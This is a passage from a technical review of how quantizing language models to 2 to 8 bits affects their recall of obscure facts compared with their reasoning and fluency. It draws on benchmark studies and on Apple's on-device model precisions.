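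Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights. This relationship explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. It implies a score of about 32% for a phone model with 3 billion weights, or a little over two full tiers out of seven. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size showed no statistically significant monthly gain, although scores on reasoning tests rose quickly over the same period. A phone model released this year therefore probably knows about as many obscure facts as one of the same size from 2023.

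Two outside researchers checked the first version of Li's paper and found that the code didn't score the tiers as described, and that Li's estimates of the size of undisclosed models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li's revised version drops the penalty and counts only the share of questions a model gets right. It reports that different penalties would change the size estimates by a factor of two or three but barely affect how well the line fits.

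An automated check flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions as defective. Of these, 59 involved a researcher who shared a name with another researcher, 29 had an ambiguous subject, and one had a wrong answer. Most were in the harder tiers. Removing the flagged questions improved the fit from 90.0% to 91.0%.

The disputed size estimates matter little for quantization, because studying it means comparing versions of one model. Two other features of the method matter more. It counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so rounding could lower a model's score by making it more cautious, even if it lost no facts. Four of the six landmark models are from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the lower tiers partly measure what is obscure to Qwen models of particular sizes.

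### Fifty-five versions of one model

Migdał's 2026 blog post *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly* used these questions to test 55 quantizations of one model, Qwen3.6 27B, which has 27 billion weights. Other people had published some of the quantized files, and Migdał made the rest with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The full-precision model scored as follows. The last row converts the percentages into numbers of answers, at 200 questions a tier.

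| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 97.5% | 78.5% | 38% | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Correct answers | 199 | 195 | 157 | 76 | 20 | 6 | 8 |

The average is 47%, about what Li's line predicts for a model of this size. The sharp fall between tiers 3 and 4 is partly due to how the test was constructed, since tier 4 consists of questions that Qwen 3 32B, a closely related model of similar size, got wrong.

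Migdał reports that the most obscure facts were lost first, but he gives results by tier only in a chart that averages versions of similar file size, so exact losses for each tier are not available. Quantizations at 5 bits or more scored the same as the original. Migdał considers a good 4-bit version "likely" to be fine. Accuracy dropped among the 3-bit versions and more steeply at 2 bits.

Overall accuracy fell as KL divergence from the original model rose, with a correlation of −0.98. This fits the idea that rounding noise overturns narrow leads, since more noise should overturn more of them. The support is weak, though, because almost any damage that grows as the number of bits falls would produce a strong correlation.

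Migdał also compared the rounded versions with other models of the same file size. The 4-bit versions were more accurate than models with fewer weights, which agrees with Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's advice to prefer more weights at 4 bits. At the lowest precisions, accuracy fell faster than it would have if he had switched to a smaller model. His explanation is that a small model is still fitted to the training data, while rounding after training doesn't use that data. Quantization-aware training does use it, so it might preserve facts that these 55 versions lost, though he didn't test this.

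This result comes from one author's unreviewed experiment on one model, Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up about 13.5 GB at 4 bits and is far too large for a phone. It may not hold for a model with a ninth as many weights, especially since Wang and colleagues found that smaller models in a family lost more of their recall.

### Lost facts and facts never learned

A tier's score can fall only as far as the number of questions the model answered correctly at full precision allows. Qwen3.6 27B gave six correct answers in tier 6 at full precision, so even a quantization that destroyed all of them would lower the tier's score by only 3 points. If the same quantization destroyed a quarter of the 76 correct answers in tier 4, that score would fall by 9.5 points. A chart of accuracy by tier would make tier 4 look more than three times as fragile, although the model had lost a much larger share of what it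 knew in tier 6. Statisticians call this a floor effect.

Switching to proportions doesn't solve the problem, because with only six answers, losing two would be a fall of a third, and two answers could easily change by chance. Some of the correct answers in the rarest tiers are probably also guesses, which would help explain why the model did slightly better in tier 7 than in tier 6. Li acknowledges that lucky or partly informed guesses contribute to tier 7 scores, and lists nine tier 7 questions that are too easy for the tier because more than a quarter of all tested models answered them correctly. The evidence that this model lost its most obscure facts first must therefore come mainly from tiers 4 and 5, where it had 96 correct answers in total.

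A phone model with 3 billion weights falls between the model sizes that mark tier 1 (half a billion) and tier 2 (7.6 billion), so it probably can't answer most questions beyond tier 2 even at full precision. This test could therefore only measure how rounding harms its recall of fairly familiar facts. Testing whether a phone model loses its rarest facts first would take several hundred questions near the limit of what it can answer at full precision.

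A fairer measure counts the questions that the original model answered correctly and the quantized model gets wrong, and also those that the original got wrong and the quantized model answers correctly. Without the second count, questions that the original model answered correctly by guessing can be mistaken for lost facts.

A model can also store a fact that it can't recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has encoded in its weights from facts that it can also recall, and compares the most popular fifth of facts with the least popular fifth. In 10 of 13 models, the rare facts fell much further behind in recall than in encoding. The models had stored many rare facts that they couldn't produce when asked. If rounding reverses the right answer's narrow lead over a wrong one, the right answer could end up ranked just below it, and the model could fail to recall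 a fact that it still encodes.

The three exceptions were Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion weights. The two smallest are about the size of a phone model, so failure to store rare facts may account for more of the trouble with them in models that small. Three models from one family are weak evidence, and the study didn't test the effect of rounding.

### Popular and obscure subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a question set that records how popular the subject of each question is. Full-precision models answered more accurately when the subject was more popular, for almost every kind of relationship tested. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. Some questions, such as those about a person's nationality, are easy to guess without knowing anything about the person.

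Some recent large models keep part of their knowledge in lookup tables. For each short run of tokens in the text, the model fetches a few rows of numbers from these tables and adds them into its computation. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) rounded only the tables in three such models and tested the models on PopQA.

These tables hold many facts. When Han and colleagues removed the table from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, its PopQA accuracy fell from 44.2% to 20.9%. Rounding the table lowered accuracy far less. The results below show DeepSeek's PopQA accuracy in percent, with 1,000 questions in each row. The 3-bit and 2-bit columns use plain rounding, and the 1.5-bit column uses a more elaborate code that Han and colleagues designed.

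| Popularity of subject | Original | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | No table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest fifth | 33.5 | 32.3 | 31.0 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| Second | 33.3 | 33.0 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 9.6 |
| Third | 37.9 | 37.5 | 36.7 | 35.8 | 10.8 |
| Fourth | 48.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 19.0 |
| Most popular fifth | 68.3 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 52.0 |

At 2 bits the model lost 2.5 points on the rarest subjects, or about 7% of its correct answers there, and gained 1.1 points on the most popular. At 1.5 bits it lost 10% of its correct answers on the rarest subjects. Differences of a point between neighbouring rows could be chance, but in both columns the losses shrink steadily from the rarest fifth of subjects to the most popular.

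The pattern was weaker in the other two models. At 2 bits, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next lost about 6% of its correct answers in each of the three rarest fifths of subjects and between 1% and 2% in the two most popular. LongCat-Flash-Lite showed no clear pattern and did slightly better on the rarest subjects after plain 2-bit rounding than before.

Han and colleagues also ran the fairer comparison on Qwen, with their own 2-bit code. Among questions that the original model had answered correctly, the rounded model was more likely to make mistakes about less popular subjects (a logistic regression coefficient of −0.43, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.12). But its accuracy on the rarest fifth rose from 26.1% to 26.7%, so newly correct answers must have outnumbered the new mistakes there. Narrow leads between competing answers would produce this pattern, as would lucky guesses, which are more likely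 to count as "known" facts when the subject is obscure. Either way, a user asking the rounded Qwen about rare subjects would get some different answers than from the original, but roughly as many correct ones.

The same analysis also tested whether rounding does more damage to rows of the table that the model seldom reads. The number of times the model read the least-used row for a subject had no statistically clear effect on new mistakes, although the interval was wide (−0.49 to +0.17).

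Results on other tests also suggest that obscure facts are more easily lost. With plain 2-bit rounding, DeepSeek's score on SimpleQA, a set of hard short-answer questions, fell from 17.6% to 15.5%, a loss of 21 answers out of 1,000 questions. Its score on the easier TriviaQA fell only from 87.9% to 87.8%. The SimpleQA loss disappeared when Han and colleagues used their own 2-bit code, so it depends on the quality of the rounding as well as the number of bits.

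Coarser rounding costs more. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) also rounded DeepSeek's lookup tables, from 8.25 bits per weight down to 1.25. PopQA accuracy fell from 52.4% to 46.8%, while the average over four tasks fell only from 64.3% to 62.4%. At 2.5 bits the loss on PopQA was 1.8 points, and at 3.75 bits it was 0.5. (The original model scored 8 points higher here than in the tests by Han and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

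PopQA probably blurs the difference between rare and common facts, because it sorts questions only by the popularity of the subject, whereas Kandpal and colleagues also required that a document contain the answer. Li compared questions asking for a name with questions asking for a founding or opening year. For subjects with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the average model answered 73% of the name questions and 47% of the year questions correctly. For the most obscure subjects, with pages in five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. The most popular fifth of PopQA may therefore contain many rare facts about well-known subjects, and sorting by how often the fact itself appears might show a larger difference.

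The larger problem is that these results come from lookup tables. DeepSeek's table has about 197 billion values, roughly 65 times as many as a whole phone model, and the model's other, unrounded weights can compensate when a row is slightly wrong. Most of Migdał's quantized files round every weight, so no unrounded weights are left to compensate. His losses at 3 bits were already noticeable, while DeepSeek's were about a point or less.

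## Whether recall suffers more than reasoning and fluency

The safeguard argument depends on models losing rare facts before reasoning and fluency. Researchers disagree about which suffers first, and the sharpest disagreement is between two versions of the same paper. In an earlier version, Zhou and colleagues tested 384 combinations of model and rounding settings on OPT, a model family that Meta released in 2022, and found that recall was most sensitive to the number of bits. In the fourth version, they tested 293 combinations on the newer Qwen3 and Llama-3 families and found that reasoning was most sensitive.

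### The formula in the fourth version

Zhou and colleagues sorted 14 benchmarks into three groups. The recall group has five tests with open answers, such as TriviaQA. The application group has four multiple-choice tests that need some general knowledge and some judgement, including MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. The reasoning group has five tests:

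- GSM8K and MathQA, which are sets of maths word problems
- StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each depend on several unstated facts
- OpenbookQA and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice science tests

They rounded each Qwen3 model with GPTQ at 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits. At 2, 3 and 4 bits they tried every combination of four group sizes (32 to 1,024 weights) and four calibration sets (8 to 1,024 samples). They then fitted this formula to each group of tests separately:

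−ln(accuracy) = A × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ

Here N is the number of weights, B the number of bits, C the number of calibration samples and G the group size. Accuracy is the score after correcting for guessing. The left-hand side is a loss, which is 0 for a perfect score, 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1. A more negative β means the loss grows faster as bits are removed.

| Ability | β, Qwen3 | 95% interval | β, Llama-3 | 95% interval |
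|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | −0.964 | −1.078 to −0.849 | −1.596 | −1.756 to −1.437 |
| Application | −0.982 | −1.102 to −0.863 | −1.462 | −1.655 to −1.268 |
| Reasoning | −1.356 | −1.523 to −1.189 | −1.645 | −1.911 to −1.379 |

On Qwen3 the exponent for reasoning is nearly 40% larger than the other two, and its interval doesn't overlap theirs. Zhou and colleagues present the Llama-3 results as confirmation, but there the exponents for recall and reasoning are almost equal and their intervals overlap heavily. The Llama-3 test was also smaller, with 42 combinations at only 3 and 4 bits.

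Of the 165 combinations in the Qwen3 fit, 160 are at 3 or 4 bits, so β mostly describes the change between those two precisions. The five 8-bit combinations are too few to determine the curve above 4 bits. Taken literally, the formula implies that the recall score of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model drops from about 0.41 at 8 bits to 0.27 at 4 bits, a far larger loss than other studies have measured in models of similar size.

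### From exponents to lost answers

A 40% larger exponent sounds as if reasoning loses 40% more, but it doesn't work that way. Between 4 and 3 bits everything in the formula except B stays the same, so the loss grows by a factor of (log₂ 3 / log₂ 4)^β. On Qwen3 this is 1.25 for recall, 1.26 for application and 1.37 for reasoning. Because the loss is a logarithm of the accuracy, multiplying it by 1.25 is the same as raising the accuracy to the power 1.25:

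recall at 3 bits = (recall at 4 bits)^1.25

With the same exponent, this rule lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.88 and a score of 0.30 to 0.22, so the model loses about 3% of its correct answers in the first case and 26% in the second. The model's score before rounding therefore matters as much as the ability the test measures.

The next table gives the formula's estimates for groups of 128 weights and 128 calibration samples. Each cell shows the corrected score in percent at 4 bits and at 3 bits, then the share of the 4-bit score that the model loses at 3 bits.

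| Model | Recall | Application | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17 → 11 (36%) | 41 → 32 (21%) | 25 → 15 (40%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 27 → 19 (28%) | 54 → 46 (15%) | 39 → 27 (30%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 42 → 34 (20%) | 70 → 63 (9%) | 57 → 46 (19%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37 → 24 (36%) | 54 → 42 (22%) | 31 → 18 (42%) |

Qwen3 reasoning loses more percentage points than recall at every size (12 against 8 at 4 billion weights). Reasoning also starts from a higher score, so at 4 billion weights the two lose nearly the same share of their scores. At 14 billion weights, recall loses a very slightly larger share. Differences of one or two points mean little here, because the formula's average error is 2.2 points for recall and 3.6 for reasoning, even on the Qwen3 models used to fit it.

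Application and recall have almost the same exponent, but application loses only about half as much at every size because the models did better on the application tests to begin with.

The formula is least accurate for recall when applied outside the range it was fitted on. On Qwen3-32B, which Zhou and colleagues held out as a test, its average error was 9.5 points for recall, 5.6 for reasoning and 2.9 for application. They mention only the reasoning and application results when discussing how well the formula extrapolates. Phone models fall inside the fitted range, so the large recall error weakens the claim that recall follows a stable law more than it weakens the estimates above.

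### Why the ranking may have reversed

The simplest explanation is the change of models. Models from OPT's generation solved very few multi-step maths problems at full precision, so rounding had little reasoning ability to remove, and this floor effect makes reasoning look robust. Qwen3 models start with much more reasoning ability, so rounding can remove some of it.

The fourth version itself contains evidence that the model family matters. The exponent for recall is −0.964 on Qwen3 and −1.596 on Llama-3, a wider gap than the one between recall and reasoning within either family. Someone who tested only Llama-3 would probably conclude that recall and reasoning are equally fragile.

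The choice of scoring rule alone could reverse the ranking. The recall tests have open answers, so guessing earns almost nothing, while four of the five reasoning tests offer between two and five options. If we assume for simplicity that every reasoning question has four options, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's estimated reasoning scores of 39% and 27%, which are corrected for guessing, correspond to raw scores of about 54% and 45%. Between 4 and 3 bits, reasoning loses 16% of its raw score or 30% of its corrected score, while recall loses 28%. The same model would therefore support either the earlier or the later paper's conclusion, depending on the scoring rule.

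The choice of tests matters too, and studies can classify the same test differently. Zhou and colleagues count ARC-Challenge as reasoning, while another recent comparison counts it as knowledge.

The fourth version is the better guide to phones because its models are newer and its scores allow for guessing. But none of its five recall tests targets rare facts, and two of them count an answer as correct if it is among the model's top five candidates. If rounding pushes a right answer from first place to third, the user no longer sees it, but it still counts as correct on those two tests. They therefore probably understate how much recall a phone user would lose.

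### What 4-bit rounding did to two ordinary models

In *UNICOMP* (2026), the comparison that classifies ARC-Challenge as knowledge, von Rad, Cao and Geiger tested models compressed by pruning, quantization and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) on more than 40 data sets. They report that compression largely preserves "factual recall" and does much more damage to multi-step reasoning. The table shows the raw percentage scores of their two main models, each in its original form and two 4-bit versions.

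| Test | Llama 8B, original | AWQ | GPTQ | Qwen 7B, original | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 79.7 |
| MMLU-type questions in 14 languages | 56.0 | 54.2 | 49.3 | 60.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 73.3 | 71.6 | 86.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| MATH-500 | 30.2 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 72.6 |

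The 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama solved 99 of the 500 competition maths problems in MATH-500, down from 151 for the original, but lost nothing on MMLU. If MMLU measures recall, then reasoning suffered more than recall in this case.

The knowledge score used by von Rad and colleagues doesn't measure recall in the sense that matters here. Every test behind it offers answer options, so none asks a model to produce a fact, and several, such as HellaSwag, are about common sense. In the terms used by Zhou and colleagues, von Rad and colleagues compared application with reasoning, and both papers agree that application survives rounding better. The von Rad results don't show how well a rounded model would answer an open question about an obscure fact.

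The Qwen model lost almost no reasoning ability. Its GSM8K score barely changed, and its MATH-500 score, which started much higher than Llama's, fell by 3 points. Llama was already near its limit on competition maths and lost a third of its correct answers with GPTQ. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern within recall, where the kinds of fact the model had only half learned suffered most. Rounding may do the most damage to whatever a model does unreliably, whether remembering or reasoning. If so, rare facts and hard maths problems are both fragile because models have a weak grasp of them.

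The multilingual row fits this idea. With GPTQ, Llama's score on the English exam didn't change, but its score on similar questions in 14 languages dropped by almost 7 points. Much of the training text is in English, so models have probably learned less firmly the knowledge they can use only in other languages. Poor calibration could also explain the drop, and von Rad and colleagues cite earlier work in which better-chosen calibration data improved multilingual performance.

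They also tested two models of phone size, with 3 billion weights, and report the same gap between knowledge and reasoning under compression.

### Where recall breaks down inside a model

Direct tests of recall at 4 bits show a small loss. Wang and colleagues tested Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on simple facts made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as who a person's father is. All three 4-bit methods (GPTQ, AWQ and the one in BitsAndBytes, a software library) lowered accuracy on every model. The 8-bit GPTQ and BitsAndBytes versions did about as well as the originals.

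Wang and colleagues continue a line of research that includes *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how compression affects the knowledge stored in a model's weights. They looked for where in the model the loss occurs. They scored each neuron (a small unit of the network) by how much it raises the probability of the right answer, took the 300 highest-scoring neurons in the original model, and counted how many neurons in the rounded model scored at least as high as the lowest of those 300. The count fell, mostly in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the neurons' contributions dropped most in the final two layers. In Llama3-8B, they dropped in the middle and later layers and rose in the last ones.

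This suggests that rounding both weakens the support for the right answer and adds random noise to it, and either effect would narrow the right answer's lead over wrong ones. But Wang and colleagues chose the four kinds of fact in this analysis because accuracy on them had dropped noticeably, so one would expect to find weaker support for the right answer in this sample.

Another of their experiments helps separate recall from reasoning by using two-step questions, such as "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?" The model first has to recall Mary Shelley without naming her, and then recall her birthplace. Quantization reduced accuracy on the first step by as much as 30% and on the second by 4% on average. The real contrast is smaller, because the first figure is a worst case and the second is an average. The loss on the complete question was closely correlated with the loss on the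 first step (rank correlation 0.93). Overall the loss was mild, averaging 0.77% for Qwen2.5-7B.

A model can fail a reasoning question because it has lost a fact. In the reasoning group used by Zhou and colleagues, only the two maths tests state everything the model needs. StrategyQA, OpenbookQA and ARC-Challenge rely on stored knowledge, so some of the damage reported under reasoning is probably lost recall. The reverse is much less common, because a recall question such as naming a composer doesn't need any working.

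### Errors in long answers

Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning is fragile because small errors accumulate over a long chain of steps. Suppose that rounding lowers the chance of getting any one step right from 99% to 97%, and that a single wrong step spoils the answer:

| Steps in the answer | Original | Rounded | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 2% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 18% |
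| 30 | 74% | 40% | 46% |

Rounding damages each step equally, but a test with long answers shows a much larger loss than a test of one-word answers. A reader might therefore conclude that rounding harms reasoning in particular.

Llama's losses in the 4-bit comparison roughly match what this account predicts. It lost 5–7% of its correct answers on the school-level problems of GSM8K and 27–34% on the competition problems of MATH-500. But the competition problems are harder as well as longer, so the larger loss could come from either difference or both. Qwen lost much less, 0% on GSM8K and 4–5% on MATH-500, perhaps because its chance of error at each step was lower from the start.

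The idea that errors build up in written working explains less of Zhou and colleagues' results than they suggest. They scored models on multiple-choice tests by the probability given to each listed option, so the models wrote out no working on those tests. Only GSM8K, one of their five reasoning tests, requires a written answer. A proper check would compare GSM8K with the other four, or group the problems by the number of steps they need.

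Reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer, should be the most at risk. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), as cited by Von Rad and colleagues, found that reasoning in such models degraded substantially under several kinds of quantization. However, the calculation above ignores the chance that a model will notice and correct a mistake during a long answer, so the real losses could be smaller than it implies.

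### Answer options and partial knowledge

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. It can therefore understate the loss when a model partly remembers facts. For example, suppose the original model knows 60 answers outright on a 100-question test and can rule out two of the four options on the other 40. Its expected score is 60 + 20 = 80. If rounding leaves 20 of the known facts only partly remembered, so that the model can still rule out two options, the expected score falls to 40 + 30 = 70. The corrected scores are 73% and 60%, a relative loss of 18%. On open-ended questions, the scores would be 60% and 40%, a relative loss of 33%.

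Multiple-choice tests therefore understate lost recall even after the correction, and no formula can fix this unless we know how much partial knowledge the model retains. Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for all four application tests and open-ended questions for all five recall tests, so the difference in format may explain part of the gap between the two groups.

Von Rad and colleagues don't correct for guessing. This makes no difference to the MMLU results for 4-bit models, because those scores hardly moved, but it matters a lot for their claims about pruning. Deleting half of Llama's weights with the Wanda method lowered its MMLU score from 61.4% to 40.6%. Judged by these raw scores, the model kept 66% of its knowledge, but judged by the corrected scores (48.5% and 20.8%), it kept 43%. Their average retention figures for that model were 84% for knowledge and 40% for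 reasoning, and the true gap between the two is probably much smaller.

The reasoning score in that comparison is noisy because one of its three tests, GPQA-Diamond, is small. It has 198 very difficult science questions with four options each, so guessing would get about 50 right. The original Llama got 66, the AWQ version 62 and the GPTQ version 56. The reasoning score gives this test the same weight as the much larger GSM8K. For Qwen, AWQ kept 95.4% of the reasoning score and GPTQ kept 99.1%, and nearly all of the difference comes from about seven GPQA-Diamond answers.

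### Calibration text and the choice of method

If calibration samples mostly protect the weights that common text uses, rare facts should suffer when there are few samples. Zhou and colleagues describe recall as the calibration-sensitive ability because its exponent is −0.040, with a 95% interval (−0.078 to −0.002) that barely excludes zero. The exponent for reasoning is −0.034, with an interval that includes zero. The two exponents are too close to establish a difference.

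The size of the calibration set also has little effect at 4 bits. In the formula, increasing it from 8 samples to 1,024 raises the 4-billion-weight model's recall from about 26% to 27%. All the samples came from C4, a large collection of web pages. Nobody in these studies calibrated a model on text about obscure subjects, which would test more directly whether calibration determines which facts a model retains.

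Wang and colleagues found that BitsAndBytes, which rounds the weights without calibration text, preserved recall best. GPTQ and AWQ both rely on calibration text. This result would be expected if calibration sacrifices facts that the sample text doesn't mention, but the methods also differ in other ways, including how they space the allowed values.

Calibration can also favour reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues chose calibration data to suit the task and improved the reasoning scores of pruned models by up to 50%. If the same holds for quantization, the ability a quantized model loses first would depend partly on the text its developer used for calibration.

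### Fluency

None of these studies had people judge the fluency of a rounded model's writing. HellaSwag is a rough substitute, because choosing a sensible ending for a passage depends on the ordinary patterns of language. Rounding to 4 bits changed HellaSwag scores by less than a point. Perplexity is another rough substitute, and careful 4-bit rounding raised it only modestly in a 3-billion-weight Llama model.

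The claim that rare facts are lost before fluency has more support than the claim that they are lost before reasoning. At 3 bits, the proportional drop in score for the application group, which includes HellaSwag, was about half the drop for recall. In the biography experiments, ternary models also lost far more of their facts than expected from their perplexity.

Instruction following is closer to what a phone assistant mostly does, and it held up less well. On a test of whether models obey precise instructions, quantizing Llama to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered its score from 28.3% to 25.3%, while the AWQ version's score didn't change. A phone user might notice a failure to follow instructions sooner than a missing date.

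### Two bits

Zhou and colleagues analysed 2-bit models separately from the main fit because these models behave differently. Those with fewer than 2 billion weights failed on every kind of test, whatever the group size or calibration set, and the formula couldn't describe their scores at all.

Models with 4 billion or more weights could keep some of their recall and application, but only with small groups and enough calibration text. At 3 and 4 bits, the exponent for group size is 0.064 for recall, so going from groups of 32 to 1,024 increases the loss by about a quarter. At 2 bits the exponent is about 0.60, so the same change multiplies the loss by eight. A model that scored 30% on recall with groups of 32 would score almost zero with groups of 1,024. Calibration also matters much more at 2 bits, where using 1,024 samples instead of 8 roughly halves the loss.

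Groups of 32 with 16-bit scales bring a 2-bit model to 2.5 bits per weight, which reduces its advantage over 3 bits.

Reasoning scores stayed low at every setting, and the formula explained only 22% of their variation, compared with 91% for recall and 87% for application. A large enough 2-bit model can still answer some trivia questions while it fails at multi-step problems, which is the opposite of the pattern the safeguard argument depends on.

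A phone model with 3 billion weights falls between two Qwen3 models that were tested, one with 1.7 billion weights, where everything collapsed, and one with 4 billion, where some recall survived. The Llama-3 tests included a model of about 3 billion weights but stopped at 3 bits.

### The first premise at each precision

The table compares recall with other abilities and shows which part of the premise holds at each precision under post-training quantization. The evidence on rare versus common facts comes from separate experiments, such as the test of Qwen3.6 on facts of varying obscurity.

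| Bits | Recall against fluency and application | Recall against reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No clear difference, since both are nearly intact | No clear difference |
| 4 | Recall loses slightly more in open questions | Not supported: reasoning loses as much or more in some models |
| 3 | Recall loses about twice the share | Roughly equal |
| 2 | Both partly survive in larger models and collapse in small ones | Reversed: reasoning fails first |

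At 8 bits, Wang and colleagues found recall close to the original, and Zhou and colleagues' curves for 8 bits and full precision overlap. Von Rad and colleagues found losses at 8 bits, including about 12% on reasoning for Llama, but their method also rounds intermediate results. Rounding only the weights to 8 bits gives no meaningful protection.

At 4 bits the losses are small enough that which ability suffers most depends on the model and the quantization method. Llama lost more reasoning than knowledge, while Qwen lost little of either. Neither comparison included open questions about obscure subjects. A model might lose some long-tail facts, or the ability to solve some of the hardest reasoning problems, without these averages showing it.

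The case that quantization harms recall more than fluency is strongest at 3 bits, but it does not extend to reasoning. A 3-bit phone model would probably still write well and choose sensible answers from a list, but it would miss perhaps a third of the open trivia questions that its 4-bit version answered correctly. It would also solve about a third fewer multi-step problems. Rounding a model to 3 bits would therefore not remove its hazardous facts while leaving its problem-solving intact.

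Quantization-aware training could change the results in any of these rows, since all three studies rounded finished models. The biography experiments suggest that this training preserves much of a model's recall, but they did not test reasoning. A decisive test would compare one phone-sized model at each precision, with and without this training, on open questions about rare facts and on maths problems of varying length. The full-precision model would have to answer the same share of each set correctly. Otherwise, a difference between the two drops in accuracy might only reflect how well the model did on each set before rounding.

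## The precision of the models that phones ship

Most of the studies so far rounded finished models, and the damage they found depended heavily on the number of bits. Whether the same damage occurs on phones depends on which models developers install there and how they round them.

### Apple's on-device models

Apple has included a language model in its operating systems since 2024 and has replaced it twice.

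| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 3 billion | 3.7 on average | 1.4 GB |
| 2025 | about 3 billion | 2, but 4 for the token table | about 0.8 GB |
| 2026, Core | 3 billion | unpublished | unpublished |
| 2026, Core Advanced | 20 billion | about 2 | 4.95 GB |

The first two sizes are the number of weights times the bits per weight. The last comes from a measurement on a Mac.

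On its research page for the 2024 model, Apple describes a mixture of 2-bit and 4-bit weights stored by palettization. Ordinary rounding uses evenly spaced values, but palettization uses a small table whose entries can lie anywhere, so they can cluster where most of the weights are. A 2-bit code picks one of four entries and a 4-bit code one of sixteen. A four-entry table could store the example weights −0.30, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.47 exactly, but a real table has to serve far more weights. According to Apple's full report on the 2024 model, every 16 rows or columns of a weight matrix share one table, so if the matrix has 2,000 columns, a table shared by 16 rows serves 32,000 weights.

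Apple (2025) reports using quantization-aware training (QAT) at 2 bits per weight for the next version of its model. The embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, has 4-bit weights. With 150,000 tokens and an assumed 2,000 numbers for each, this table would have 300 million weights, a tenth of the model, and would raise the average to 2.2 bits per weight. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, questions whether the model uses 2 bits throughout and describes it as palettized. That description fits the 2024 version, and Apple's report is the better source for the 2025 one.

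Two bits allow four values. Apple placed them at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the scale, and found that training went more smoothly than with −2, −1, 0 and 1. Apple also let the scale change during training. If the largest of the four example weights sets the scale, at 0.47/1.5 = 0.31, the weights become −0.16, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.47. With a scale of 0.25, they become −0.38, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.38, which makes the largest weight less accurate but reduces the total squared error by more than a third.

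Apple found that 2-bit training was more sensitive to its settings than full-precision training, and that lower learning rates made it more stable. This is surprising because ternary models in the biography experiments lost much of their capacity during long training at low learning rates. The two findings may not conflict, since Apple judged stability by training loss and benchmark scores, which would not necessarily reveal a loss of rare facts.

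In June 2026, Apple announced the two on-device models of its third generation. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights, like its predecessors. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which it uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. The device stores all of Core Advanced in flash, the slower memory that also holds photos and apps. A small block of weights processes the prompt and selects groups of weights called "experts", and the device loads only those into working memory. According to Punto Informatico's *Apple svela dettagli sui nuovi modelli on-device e cloud*, Core needs 8 GB of memory, while Core Advanced needs at least 12 GB and a recent chip.

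Apple said that it used QAT for both models but didn't give the number of bits. It promised a technical report for later that summer. In October, Simon (2026) wrote in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple had still not published a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model. He measured Core Advanced on a Mac without opening any model file and found that the 20 billion weights occupy a 4.95 GB file. That is an average of 2.0 bits per weight, or 2.2 if the file leaves out the 636 MiB of weights that stay loaded in memory. Some weights may have more bits and others fewer.

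The larger model casts doubt on the assumption that a phone can hold only a few billion weights. Based on Li's test of obscure facts, a model with 20 billion weights would score about 13 points higher than one with 3 billion, before any loss from rounding. If this relationship between size and score holds for a model that uses only part of its weights for each prompt, the newest iPhones could hold more rare facts than earlier ones, even at the same 2 bits per weight.

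### Mixed precision

In a mixed-precision model, some groups of weights have more bits than others. If a share *s* of the weights has 2 bits and the rest have 4, the average is 4 − 2*s* bits. Apple's average of 3.7 bits therefore corresponds to about 15% of the weights at 2 bits, ignoring the space the tables take up. Apple said it could compress the model to 3.5 bits, which would mean about 25% of the weights at 2 bits.

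A developer wants to give fewer bits to the weights that affect accuracy least. Suppose a model has four layers of equal size, and tests show that rounding each of them to 2 bits instead of 4 would lower accuracy by 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 4 points. Rounding the first two to 2 bits brings the average down to 3 bits and lowers accuracy by about 0.4 points. Rounding the last two instead saves the same amount of space but lowers accuracy by about 5 points. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) makes this choice during training, so the model learns the number of bits for each group of weights along with the weights themselves.

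Mixed precision is also common when people put open models on Android phones. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of speed and energy use on such phones, quantized every model after training to two popular 4-bit formats. Q4_K_M uses different precisions for different blocks of weights, and IQ4_XS uses calibration text to estimate which weights are important.

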